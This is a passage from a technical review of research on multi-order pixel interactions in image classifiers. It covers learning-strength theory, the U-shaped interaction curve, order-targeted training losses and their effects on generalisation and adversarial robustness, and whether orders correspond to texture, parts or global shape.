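Training changes each parameter of a network according to the output's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. Since the output is a weighted sum of interactions, its gradient is also a sum, with one term for each pair of regions at each order. Deng and colleagues use the size of these terms to measure how strongly a network learns each order.

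The part for I^(m)(i,j) is its weight in the output, (n−1−m)/(n(n−1)), times its gradient. That gradient is itself an average over all C(n−2,m) contexts of m regions. The proof assumes that the gradients for single contexts average zero, are independent of one another and have the same variance at every order. Under these assumptions, gradients from different contexts partly cancel, and an average over K contexts shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The learning strength of order m is then proportional to

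F^(m) = (n−1−m) / √C(n−2,m)

For ten regions, the formula gives these strengths relative to order 0:

| Order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Relative learning strength | 1 | 0.314 | 0.147 | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.111 |

Each pair has only one context at orders 0 and 8, so nothing cancels there. Order 8 is still nine times weaker than order 0 because its weight in the output is nine times smaller.

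That difference between the two ends depends on how we write the output. As shown earlier, we can also write it as leave-one-out values minus interactions, with weights proportional to m+1. The same proof then gives the mirror image of the table, with order 8 nine times stronger than order 0. The dip in the middle is the only part of the prediction common to both versions.

#### Fitting the formula to real networks

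The formula doesn't match the measured curves if n is the actual number of regions. On a 14 × 14 grid, n is 196. The relative learning strength is below 10^−8 at order 10 (about 0.05n), where measured interactions are strong, and falls to about 10^−29 at order 97. At the highest order it is 1/195. The formula therefore predicts a spike at order 0, a much smaller one at the highest order, and almost nothing in between.

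Deng and colleagues instead use a smaller number, n′, arguing that networks represent images redundantly and so have fewer effective dimensions than there are regions. The curve then fits the measurements well, but n′ is adjustable, and the theorem is about sets of actual regions. The redundancy argument doesn't explain why contexts made of actual regions should cancel as if there were only a few regions.

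They also tested the assumption that the gradients average zero. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, they calculated gradients for ten images, with ten pairs per image and 1,000 contexts per pair, and projected them onto the five directions in which they varied most. The averages were close to zero compared with the spread, but the spread increased with order. After 40 epochs, the standard deviation in the main direction was 0.40 at order 0.05n, 0.87 at 0.5n and 1.55 at 0.95n.

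Deng and colleagues consider these differences negligible compared with the differences in the number of contexts. This is true for 196 regions but not when n′ is small. When n′ is 10, adjusting for the measured spread raises the predicted strength of the middle order from 0.066 to about 0.14 and that of the highest order from 0.111 to about 0.43.

The test also doesn't check that gradients from different contexts are independent, which is the assumption the cancellation depends on most. Averages over all pairs could be close to zero even if the gradients were mostly positive for one pair and mostly negative for another, in which case little would cancel within each pair. Some dependence is likely, because contexts that share many visible regions produce similar images.

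### Weak interactions or cancelling ones?

The same cancellation can affect the measurement directly. Relative interaction strength averages over contexts before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative interactions of the same pair cancel.

In the earlier network that needs any two of eye, beak and wing, any two of these parts have an interaction of 1 if the third is hidden and −1 if it is visible. With the grass as the fourth region, the average interaction for each pair of these parts is 1 at order 0, 0 at order 1 and −1 at order 2. The relative strengths are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which form a U. The individual interactions are equally strong at every order, but at order 1 they are 1 and −1, so they cancel in the average.

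The dip can also appear when only a few regions act together. If we add more irrelevant regions to this network's input, the average interaction is 1 − 2m/(n−2). Its absolute value falls linearly from 1 at the lowest order to zero at the middle order, then rises linearly back to 1 at the highest.

Sampling adds to the contrast, because each pair has only one context at the lowest and highest orders but is averaged over 100 sampled contexts at the orders between them. If the interactions in different contexts were independent and varied around zero by the same amount at every order, the measured strength would be ten times as high at the two ends as at any order between them.

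The measured decline is more gradual, possibly because of how much the contexts overlap. Two random contexts that each show 5% of the regions differ in only about 9.5% of all regions, since most are hidden in both. They differ in half of the regions at 50% visibility and in about 9.5% at 95%. Contexts therefore vary most at middle orders, where a pair's interactions have the most opportunity to change sign. Deng and colleagues' 2025 paper also points to variety among contexts, but measures it by the number of possible contexts, which is already enormous at 5% visibility on a fine grid.

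A direct check would average |Δv(i,j,S)| over the contexts, taking the absolute value before averaging rather than after. If this average were the same at every order, networks would respond to pairs of regions just as strongly in half-covered images as in others, but less consistently. The ratio D^(m) discussed earlier compares these two averages, so the check requires no new network runs. Measuring an untrained network would also help, since a U shape there couldn't come from learning.

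### Radar images and human observers

The curve also depends on the images. *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN’s Cognition between SAR and Optical* compared photographs from ten ImageNet classes with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten classes of ground vehicles. A moving antenna builds up SAR images from radar echoes. In AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the photographs gave the usual U shape, but interactions on radar images were strongest at intermediate orders.

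The formula for learning strength can't produce such a peak for any value of n′, because its largest value is always at order 0. The number of regions was also the same for both kinds of image. So either at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails on the radar images, or learning strength doesn't determine the size of the interactions a network ends up with.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the backgrounds are responsible. A few patches of sea can indicate that a photograph shows a whale rather than a lion, but the plain background of a radar image gives little information about the vehicle, so the network needs more of the image. The filling could also contribute, since a uniform patch may look less out of place on a plain background than in a photograph.

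The study was small, with five images per class, a 9 × 9 grid and 50 contexts per pair and order. It stopped at order 0.9n, so it could have missed a narrow rise at the highest orders, although the photographs showed a rise within the same range. The printed formula for interaction strength creates a larger uncertainty because it has no absolute value. If the calculation followed that formula, interactions of opposite sign also cancelled across pairs and images, and the curves aren't directly comparable with those of Deng and colleagues.

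#### Do people learn most from the middle?

Deng and colleagues contrast networks with people, who recognise little in a few scattered patches and gain little from the last few patches of a nearly complete image. People therefore learn most from patches added in between, where networks' interactions are weakest. Feng and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how confident they were that masked images contained a specific object. Confidence changed most between neighbouring levels of masking when the levels were intermediate. This peak occurred with less of the image visible for photographs than for radar images.

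This comparison is between two different quantities. The change in confidence is a *first* difference of the masking curve, like the average Shapley value of an order, whereas the average interaction is a *second* difference. Suppose a person's confidence is 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 as the visible share of an image rises from 0 to 100% in equal steps. The gains are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so the person learns most in the middle. But the differences between successive gains are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and their absolute values form a U.

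So a network could gain information from patches the same way this person does and still have its weakest average interactions at the middle order. To compare people and networks fairly, we would have to calculate the same difference for both.

### Training networks to favour chosen orders

The U shape describes what ordinary training produces, not what networks are able to represent. Deng and colleagues designed two additional losses, quantities that training tries to reduce, to strengthen or weaken chosen orders. Both use the signal introduced earlier,

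V(r₂n) − (r₂/r₁)·V(r₁n)

where r₁ and r₂ are visible fractions of the image and r₁ is smaller. During training, the researchers calculate this signal for the raw score of every class from two random sets of visible regions, with the smaller set inside the larger. A softmax then turns the signals into class probabilities. The loss that favours orders trains the network to give the correct class a high probability. The loss that suppresses orders pushes all classes towards the same probability, so that the signal contains no evidence for any of them.

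According to its weight formula, the signal includes interactions of orders 0 to r₂n − 2, with the largest weight near r₁n. In practice, the losses mainly changed the orders between r₁n and r₂n. For example, favouring orders 0.3n to 0.7n raised their relative strength in AlexNet. Favouring two separate ranges at once produced a curve with two peaks. Training took about three times as long as usual, rising from 0.46 to 1.36 hours for AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

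#### What happens when r₁ is zero?

When r₁ = 0, the signal's formula divides by zero, so Deng and colleagues replace the signal with V(r₂n) − V(0), the average output for a partly visible image minus the output for a fully hidden one. This replacement isn't the limit of the original formula, and it includes the effects of regions shown alone, which the original signal cancels. For the bird network with r₂ = 0.5, the replacement signal is V(2) − V(0) = 1. Half of it comes from the eye alone and half from the interaction between eye and beak.

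This matters because the researchers created their "high-order" networks by suppressing the range from 0 to 0.5n. The loss weakens low-order interactions, but it also removes the effects of single regions, because it trains the network to favor no class when half of the image is visible. All the evidence for a class then has to appear as the second half of the image is revealed.

The losses also train networks on masked images, which the ordinary networks in the comparison never saw. The "low-order" networks suppress the range from 0.7n to n, which requires the differences between class scores at 70% visibility to be about 70% of those for the full image. Training on partly covered images is a common way to reduce overfitting, where a network learns details of the training data that don't carry over to new data. A network trained on the same masked images, but without a preference for any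 order, would show how much of an effect comes from the masking.

#### Fitting and generalisation

The 2025 paper compares how well the networks fit the training data and how much worse they do on new data. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the table combines its losses with the test accuracies from the conference version, which used the same settings:

| Network | Training loss | Gap between test and training loss | Test accuracy (%) |
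|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 86.97 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 88.52 |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 88.68 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order networks generalise better and high-order networks fit better. The first claim holds if generalisation is measured by the difference between training and test loss, and the networks ranked the same way on this measure for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and for both architectures on Tiny-ImageNet. But the low-order AlexNet classified fewer new images correctly than the other two AlexNets, and the high-order one classified the most. A confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a less confident one, so a network can have a higher test loss than another and still make slightly fewer mistakes.

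The image results don't support the claim that high-order networks fit better than normal ones. The two had equal training losses on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet the high-order networks had higher losses, 0.027 against 0.016 for AlexNet and 0.011 against 0.006 for VGG-16. Only the low-order networks clearly differed from the normal ones, and they fit less well, as one would expect from training against masked images. The comparison leaves out middle-order networks. The evidence for better fitting comes from tabular data on television commercials, where the training accuracy of a high-order MLP approached 100% while its loss on new data rose sharply.

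#### Robustness to attacks

Deng and colleagues tested robustness on the two tables, using projected gradient descent to attack the inputs. These are the percentages of attacked examples that the networks still classified correctly:

| Network and dataset | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-5, census | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| MLP-8, census | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
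| MLP-5, commercials | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| MLP-8, commercials | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

The number after "MLP" is the number of layers. Low-order networks were the most robust in all four comparisons, and high-order networks the least. The differences were much larger on the census data.

The high-order networks might be fragile for a simple reason. If the output has to stay flat until half of the variables are visible, the whole rise takes place over the other half, where the average slope doubles. Each variable then has a larger effect on the output when the input is complete, so a small change can alter the answer more easily. This explanation agrees with the claim that high-order interactions make a network vulnerable, because a sharp bend in the masking curve is a high-order interaction, but it doesn't require complicated patterns among many variables.

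The results for middle-order networks fit less well with the claim that vulnerability comes mainly from high orders. Normal networks have strong high-order interactions, yet on the census data they resisted attacks more than twice as well as networks trained to favour middle orders. Strong low-order interactions may have protected the normal networks, but the extra training may also have made the middle-order networks more fragile.

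The training settings add to this uncertainty. According to the conference version, the additional losses had ten times as much weight for the low-order and middle-order networks as for the high-order networks. The low-order and high-order networks used both a favouring and a suppressing loss, while the middle-order networks used only a favouring loss. The 2025 paper reports the same accuracies but describes networks with a single additional loss of weight 1. The networks therefore differ in more than the orders they favour, and the two papers don't make clear exactly which settings produced the accuracies.

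### Would stronger middle orders make networks better?

If ordinary networks neglect useful middle-order interactions, strengthening those interactions should improve the networks. In *MogaNet*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a convolutional network to do this. One group of its channels keeps the output of a small filter, while two other groups pass through filters that read positions two or three steps apart. A gating operation controls how much of the combined result passes to the next layer.

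Li and colleagues measured interactions on a 14 × 14 grid and report that MogaNet has stronger middle-order interactions than the networks they compared it with. MogaNet also performed well for its size, reaching ImageNet accuracies of 80.0% with 5.2 million parameters, 83.4% with 25 million and 87.8% with 181 million. Li and colleagues write that this efficiency is "probably owing to" middle-order interactions.

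Their experiments don't isolate that cause, because no step in their comparison of components changes the strength of middle orders while keeping everything else the same. The baseline reached 76.6%, and the version with all the new parts reached 79.0%. Replacing a single type of filter with the three groups of channels accounted for 0.5 points of this gain, gating for 0.7, and a new way of combining information across channels for another 0.7.

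A filter's spacing, which is a distance within the image, also doesn't determine an interaction's order. Two neighbouring regions that a small filter covers still have an interaction at every order from 0 to n−2. The design may well strengthen middle orders, but wider filters don't correspond to those orders by definition.

The middle-order networks from the conference version are a closer test, because each has the same architecture as the normal network beside it. Deng and colleagues report these test accuracies, in per cent:

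| Dataset | Training | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 88.52 | 90.50 | 90.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | Middle-order | 86.65 | 90.29 | 90.03 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Normal | 56.00 | 56.16 | 52.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Middle-order | 53.88 | 55.84 | 53.36 |

Favouring middle orders lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, though often by less than a percentage point. Networks can therefore learn stronger middle-order interactions and remain useful classifiers, but these results give no reason to expect that this would improve accuracy.

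## Do low orders capture texture and parts, and high orders global shape?

The order of an interaction is the number of other regions that are visible, wherever they lie in the image. Order therefore doesn't measure distance, although researchers often call low-order interactions "local" and high-order ones "global". Experiments are needed to show whether order is linked to texture, parts or global shape.

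### Order and distance

One network might output 1 only when ten neighbouring cells covering a bird's head are all visible, and another only when ten cells scattered along the edges of the image are all visible. Averaged over all pairs, their interactions are the same at every order. A plot of interaction strength against order therefore can't show whether a pattern is compact or scattered.

Two distant regions can also interact when nothing else is visible. Sumiyasu and colleagues (2024) describe a task in which an image shows four digits in a 2 × 2 grid and the answer is their sum, with repeated digits counted once. If two opposite corners both show a 7, each adds 7 alone, but together they add only 7. Their interaction is −7 at order 0, and at every other order too if neither remaining digit is a 7.

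Small contexts aren't usually compact either. On a 16 × 16 grid, a random context of order 0.05n has about 13 cells spread over the whole image. Only 8% of all pairs of cells lie within two cells of each other both horizontally and vertically, and the average distance between two cells is about eight cells.

Some studies, including the one by Deng and colleagues, sample only pairs of nearby regions. Even their high-order interactions are therefore between close neighbours, so anything global that appears at high orders must come from the context and not from the distance between the two regions.

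### Textures and objects

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to link orders to texture and shape. It proposes that low orders capture simple colour patterns that recur across patches of the same material, middle orders capture larger and more specific pieces of texture, and high orders capture textures that fill much of an image, such as sky or sea.

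One experiment tested the role of middle orders using KTH-TIPS-2b, a collection of photographs of 11 materials. Merging images from every pair of materials made 55 new categories, and merging images from every three materials made another 165, which gave datasets with 11, 66 and 231 categories. Three ResNets were trained on each dataset, and interactions were measured on a 32 × 32 grid. Networks trained on more categories had weaker middle-order interactions relative to the other orders.

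Cheng and colleagues explain that a network distinguishing many similar textures has to discard ambiguous combinations, which leaves only a few useful ones at middle orders. But they also say that middle orders represent the subtle differences between textures, and an increase would have fitted that description at least as well. Merging the categories also changes the task, because the network now has to detect which materials occur together.

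#### Are shapes encoded less flexibly?

Cheng and colleagues argue that a network can represent marble as many small patches or a few larger ones, but represents a bicycle through parts such as the frame. They therefore expected noise to change the orders used for textures more than those used for shapes.

The researchers used the 30 largest categories of Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs, for shapes and the 66-category dataset for textures. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on images with and without random noise (standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15) and compared the relative interaction strength at each order. Noise changed the strengths more for textures than for shapes, and the researchers conclude that networks encode shapes less flexibly.

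The comparison separates texture from shape only by using a different dataset for each. Object photographs also contain textures, and the two datasets have different numbers of categories. Noise is itself a fine texture, so it may damage the information needed to recognise a material more than it damages the outline of a bicycle. A fairer test would choose noise levels that lower accuracy equally on both datasets, and add a second disturbance that distorts shapes but preserves textures.

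#### Whole and partial bird heads

A more controlled experiment used two datasets made with pasted bird heads. In one, a network had to distinguish a whole head from part of a head. In the other, it had to distinguish images with a head from images without one, so a beak or an eye could be enough. ResNets trained on the first task had stronger high-order interactions relative to the other orders, and this pattern varied little between random initialisations.

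This is good evidence that high orders become more important when a network has to check that a pattern is complete, but it doesn't show that the pattern has to be large. In the example of a network that needs all ten cells of a bird's head, two of those cells interact only if the other eight are in the context. On a 16 × 16 grid, the probability of this is about 0.003 at order 127 and 0.45 at order 230. The interaction is therefore strongest at high orders, even though the head covers only 4% of the image.

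High orders also reflect features that have little to do with shape. Cheng and colleagues added slight noise to some training images and gave them random labels, which forced the network to memorise those images. Above order 0.8n, the average interaction was higher for these images than for normal ones. This is probably because parts of a mislabelled image still support its original class, so the network predicts the assigned label only when it can recognise the specific image.

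#### Four kinds of image

Cheng and colleagues then sorted ImageNet photographs by two measures. One was the strength of their interactions at order 0.9n in a ResNet-50, divided by the difference between the outputs for the full and fully hidden image. The other was how confidently a texture-biased or a shape-biased network classified them. Their examples fill all four combinations:

| | Weak interactions at order 0.9n | Strong interactions at order 0.9n |
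|---|---|---|
| Texture | Rape blossoms, stone walls | Red-breasted mergansers, black grouse |
| Shape | Mountain bikes, rocking chairs | Hourglasses, irons |

According to this classification, order doesn't separate texture from shape. The researchers call the left-hand column "local" and the right-hand column "global", but they didn't measure distance, and a weak interaction at order 0.9n doesn't imply a strong one at low orders. Their example of a middle-order shape is a bicycle frame, yet they put mountain bikes in the "local" column.

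The relation between order and consistency also depends on the size of the network's filters. With standard 3 × 3 filters, the interaction between two regions kept the same sign across contexts more consistently at low orders than at middle ones, but with 7 × 7 or 11 × 11 filters, higher orders were more consistent. Low orders may therefore hold the common, reusable features of a class only in networks with small filters.

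### What pictures of contexts can show

Cheng and colleagues support their interpretation with heatmaps. Each heatmap marks a pair of pixels with arrows and highlights the other pixels that collaborate strongly with that pair. At low orders, the highlighted areas look like edges, colours or small patches of texture, and at higher orders they look like larger parts of the scene.

Much of this increase in size follows from the definition, since a context of order 0.9n covers 90% of the image in any network, even an untrained one. A compact group of pixels at a low order is more informative, because the pixels could have been anywhere. But an interaction of order m averages over all contexts of that size, and a heatmap of the strongest collaborators is weak evidence about that average. To show that low orders are typically local, researchers would need to measure the distances for many pairs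 and compare them with those for randomly chosen pixels.

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, marked interacting pairs of patches on images. In a photograph of a shark, most pairs with strongly positive interactions lay on the shark, and most with interactions close to zero lay in the sea. At middle orders, pairs with strongly negative interactions also clustered on the shark. These pictures show where the network responds to pairs, but not how far apart interacting regions can be, because the researchers sampled only pairs of patches within two patches of each other.

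### Random masks and masked surroundings

Deng and colleagues tested whether the networks they had trained to favour low, middle or high orders use an object's overall structure. They measured accuracy on images with scattered parts hidden (random masking) and on images with the edges hidden and the centre intact (surrounding masking). They took much higher accuracy under surrounding masking as evidence that a network uses the overall structure.

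The networks were versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Low-order networks were about as accurate with random masks as with masked surroundings, and sometimes more accurate. High-order networks were much more accurate with masked surroundings. Normal and middle-order networks fell in between.

The object's position may account for part of the gap. If a bird fills the central quarter of the image, masking the other three quarters leaves the whole bird visible, while a random mask of the same size leaves about a quarter of it. An intact centre also preserves textures and small parts, so a network could benefit from it without using the overall outline. But all the networks were given the same kinds of images, so the object's position can't by itself explain why the gap differed between them.

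The networks' training can probably explain this result. The high-order networks had learned not to favour any class in randomly half-masked images, which is nearly the opposite of what this test requires, while the low-order networks had learned to keep class differences under random masks. Neither kind of training used masks that resembled a compact visible centre.

The masks also create different numbers of artificial edges. When a quarter of a 16 × 16 grid is visible, random masking produces about 181 borders between visible and hidden cells, while a central square produces 32. The normal networks were not trained on masked images, so their moderate gap is easier to interpret, but it could still come from these edges or from intact small parts.

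Shuffling the patches within the visible centre would test structure better, because it would keep the content and outer border but destroy the arrangement. If high-order networks then lost more accuracy than low-order ones, this would suggest that high-order networks depend more on how the parts fit together. The patches would have to be large enough to keep small parts and textures intact.

### Which orders change when a network is wrong?

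In their 2022 paper, Sumiyasu and colleagues compared the interactions in correctly classified images with those in three kinds of misclassified images. They used 50 ImageNet photographs for each kind, with 200 pairs per image and 100 contexts per pair. They plotted the median and quartiles of the interactions in individual contexts, which preserves their signs. The results for ResNet-18 and Swin-T, a vision transformer, were:

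| Misclassified images | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Little difference | Mostly negative at order 0, where correct images are mostly positive |
| Adversarial | Strongly negative from about 0.8n to n | Slight shift towards negative values |
| Fog | Weaker at low orders, stronger at high orders | Similar, with the clearest difference at 0.05n to 0.1n |

The researchers conclude that fog breaks local cooperation between pixels, while adversarial perturbations create misleading cooperation through global shapes and textures. This conclusion relies on the meanings that Cheng and colleagues had assigned to the orders. But every pair consisted of nearby patches, including those with negative high-order interactions in adversarial images. The results show that the effect of an error depends on how much else is visible, but they don't show that low and high orders involve different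 distances.

Correctly and incorrectly classified images must also differ somewhere in the decomposition, because it breaks down the output for the true class, which is lower for the misclassified images. The useful finding is therefore the order at which they differ.

Fog may weaken low-order interactions partly because it makes patches paler and more uniform, and so more like a plain filling. Lower contrast is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gaussian noise doesn't have that effect but produced a similar pattern in every network except AlexNet. The result for unaltered images is less general. DeiT-Ti, another vision transformer, showed no clear difference at low orders between correctly and incorrectly classified images, so not all transformers show the reversal seen in Swin-T.

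### Selecting patches with the smallest or largest contexts

MoXI, a 2024 method by Sumiyasu and colleagues, replaces the average over all context sizes with the two extremes. To find patches that are enough for a correct answer, it starts with no patches and adds the one that has the largest effect on its own. It then treats the patches selected so far as a single player and adds the patch with the highest sum of its order-0 value and its order-0 interaction with that player. This is equivalent to adding the patch that raises the output most at each step. A second version starts with the full image and repeatedly removes the patch whose loss lowers the output most.

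They tested the method on a small vision transformer, ViT-T, with 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs divided into 196 patches. They compared it with estimated Shapley values, with Grad-CAM, which scores regions from a network's internal features and gradients, and with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. With only 4% of the patches visible, or about eight, the accuracies were:

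| Method | Accuracy with 4% of patches visible |
|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% |
| Shapley value | 25% |
| Attention rollout | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

Hiding the 10% of patches selected by the removal version reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM and attention rollout. MoXI took an average of 0.60 seconds per image to add enough patches for a correct answer and 1.34 seconds to remove enough for a wrong one. Estimating the Shapley values took 17.9 seconds.

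The comparison favours MoXI by construction. At each step, MoXI selects the patch that most changes the network's output for the correct class, and the test then measures whether the network recognises that class. The other methods rank patches without repeatedly running the network on the partial image. The result is still useful because it shows that eight well-chosen patches are often enough for a correct answer, which is not visible in the average over random contexts of eight patches.

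The patches MoXI selected don't fit the usual description of low and high orders. When adding patches to an empty image, it often selected both the object and its background, such as a duck and the sea. When removing patches from a full image, it concentrated on distinctive parts of the object. Thus the smallest contexts led to widely separated patches and the largest to more compact areas. One reason is that neighbouring patches often contain similar information, which makes their interaction negative, so a patch from elsewhere adds more.

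### Shapes without texture

Point clouds allow a test without colour or surface texture, because the network receives only the positions of points on a three-dimensional object. In *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021) divided each object's 1,024 points into 32 regions by assigning every point to the nearest of 32 centres. They hid a region by moving its points to the centre of the whole cloud instead of deleting them, because some networks can't process a cloud with too few points.

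Five common networks tested on two datasets of objects showed strong interactions only at very low orders, yet they correctly classified between 93.5% and 95.1% of the objects in ModelNet10. Low orders can therefore contain information about shape, although effects within a single region don't appear as interactions.

Low-order interactions don't necessarily reflect local structure here either. PointNet, one of the five networks, processes each point separately before combining them all into one description. Shen and colleagues found that it responded least to changes in local edges and surfaces, and concluded that it fails to encode local structure. If PointNet follows the pattern they report for the common networks, its low-order interactions must arise when it combines points from the whole object.

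Adversarial training against rotations and shifts added strong interactions at very high orders to one of the networks, and Shen and colleagues interpret these as knowledge of global shape. They also found relatively more high-order interactions around the regions most sensitive to rotation, which they describe as abnormal large-scale structures. But they measured these interactions between each sensitive region and its nearest neighbours, so the pairs were again close together.

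The way regions are hidden may also affect the results. The adversarially trained network classified a cloud with all its points at the centre as a knife, with high confidence. Shen and colleagues repeated the training from five different initialisations, and the network classified the cloud as a knife each time. Moving points to the centre is therefore not a neutral way to hide them, at least for this network.

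#### The conflict with the U-shaped curve

Deng and colleagues later reported strong interactions at both low and high orders for the same five networks and two datasets. Their formula takes the absolute value for each pair before averaging, whereas Shen and colleagues average the interactions over all pairs in an object and then take the absolute value.

Both results could therefore be correct if positive and negative interactions largely cancel at high orders. In that case, the common networks encode high-order interactions, contrary to what Shen and colleagues conclude. Calculating both averages from the same samples would show whether the interactions cancel, without running the networks again.

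### Separating context size from distance

The experiments with whole bird heads and mislabelled images both suggest that high-order interactions become stronger when partial evidence isn't enough. But they count against the idea that high orders capture only shape, since large textures and memorised images also produce strong high-order interactions. Low orders can also involve shape, and sometimes distant parts of an image.

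To separate context size from distance, an experiment would have to independently vary the number of visible regions, the distance between the two regions in the pair, and the positions of the context regions. For example, with 25 context cells on a 16 × 16 grid, researchers could compare pairs that are one, four, eight and twelve cells apart, and at each distance place the context next to the pair, far from it or at random. At order 230, only 24 of the other cells are hidden, so researchers would instead vary where the hidden cells lie.

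If low-order interactions are local, they should become much weaker as the two cells in a pair get farther apart, with the number of visible cells held fixed. If high-order interactions depend on global structure, hiding distant cells should change the interaction between two neighbours about as much as hiding nearby ones. If only hiding nearby cells changes it, the high-order interaction could come from a small part that has to be complete, like the bird's head.

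A vision transformer that drops hidden patches from its input would be the best network for this, because compact and scattered contexts would create different numbers of artificial edges if the patches were filled in instead. Four distances, three arrangements and five context sizes make 60 combinations. With 200 pairs per combination and 100 contexts per pair, this would take 4.8 million evaluations per image, or 80 minutes at 1,000 evaluations per second.

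Distance isn't the same as texture or shape, so the images would have to vary too. Researchers could use silhouettes, which keep the outline but remove surface texture, and photographs cut into shuffled tiles, which keep the texture within each tile but destroy the outline. Measuring both kinds of image with the same network, pairs and contexts would show whether texture and shape produce different order profiles, without the dataset differences that complicate the comparison by Cheng and colleagues.
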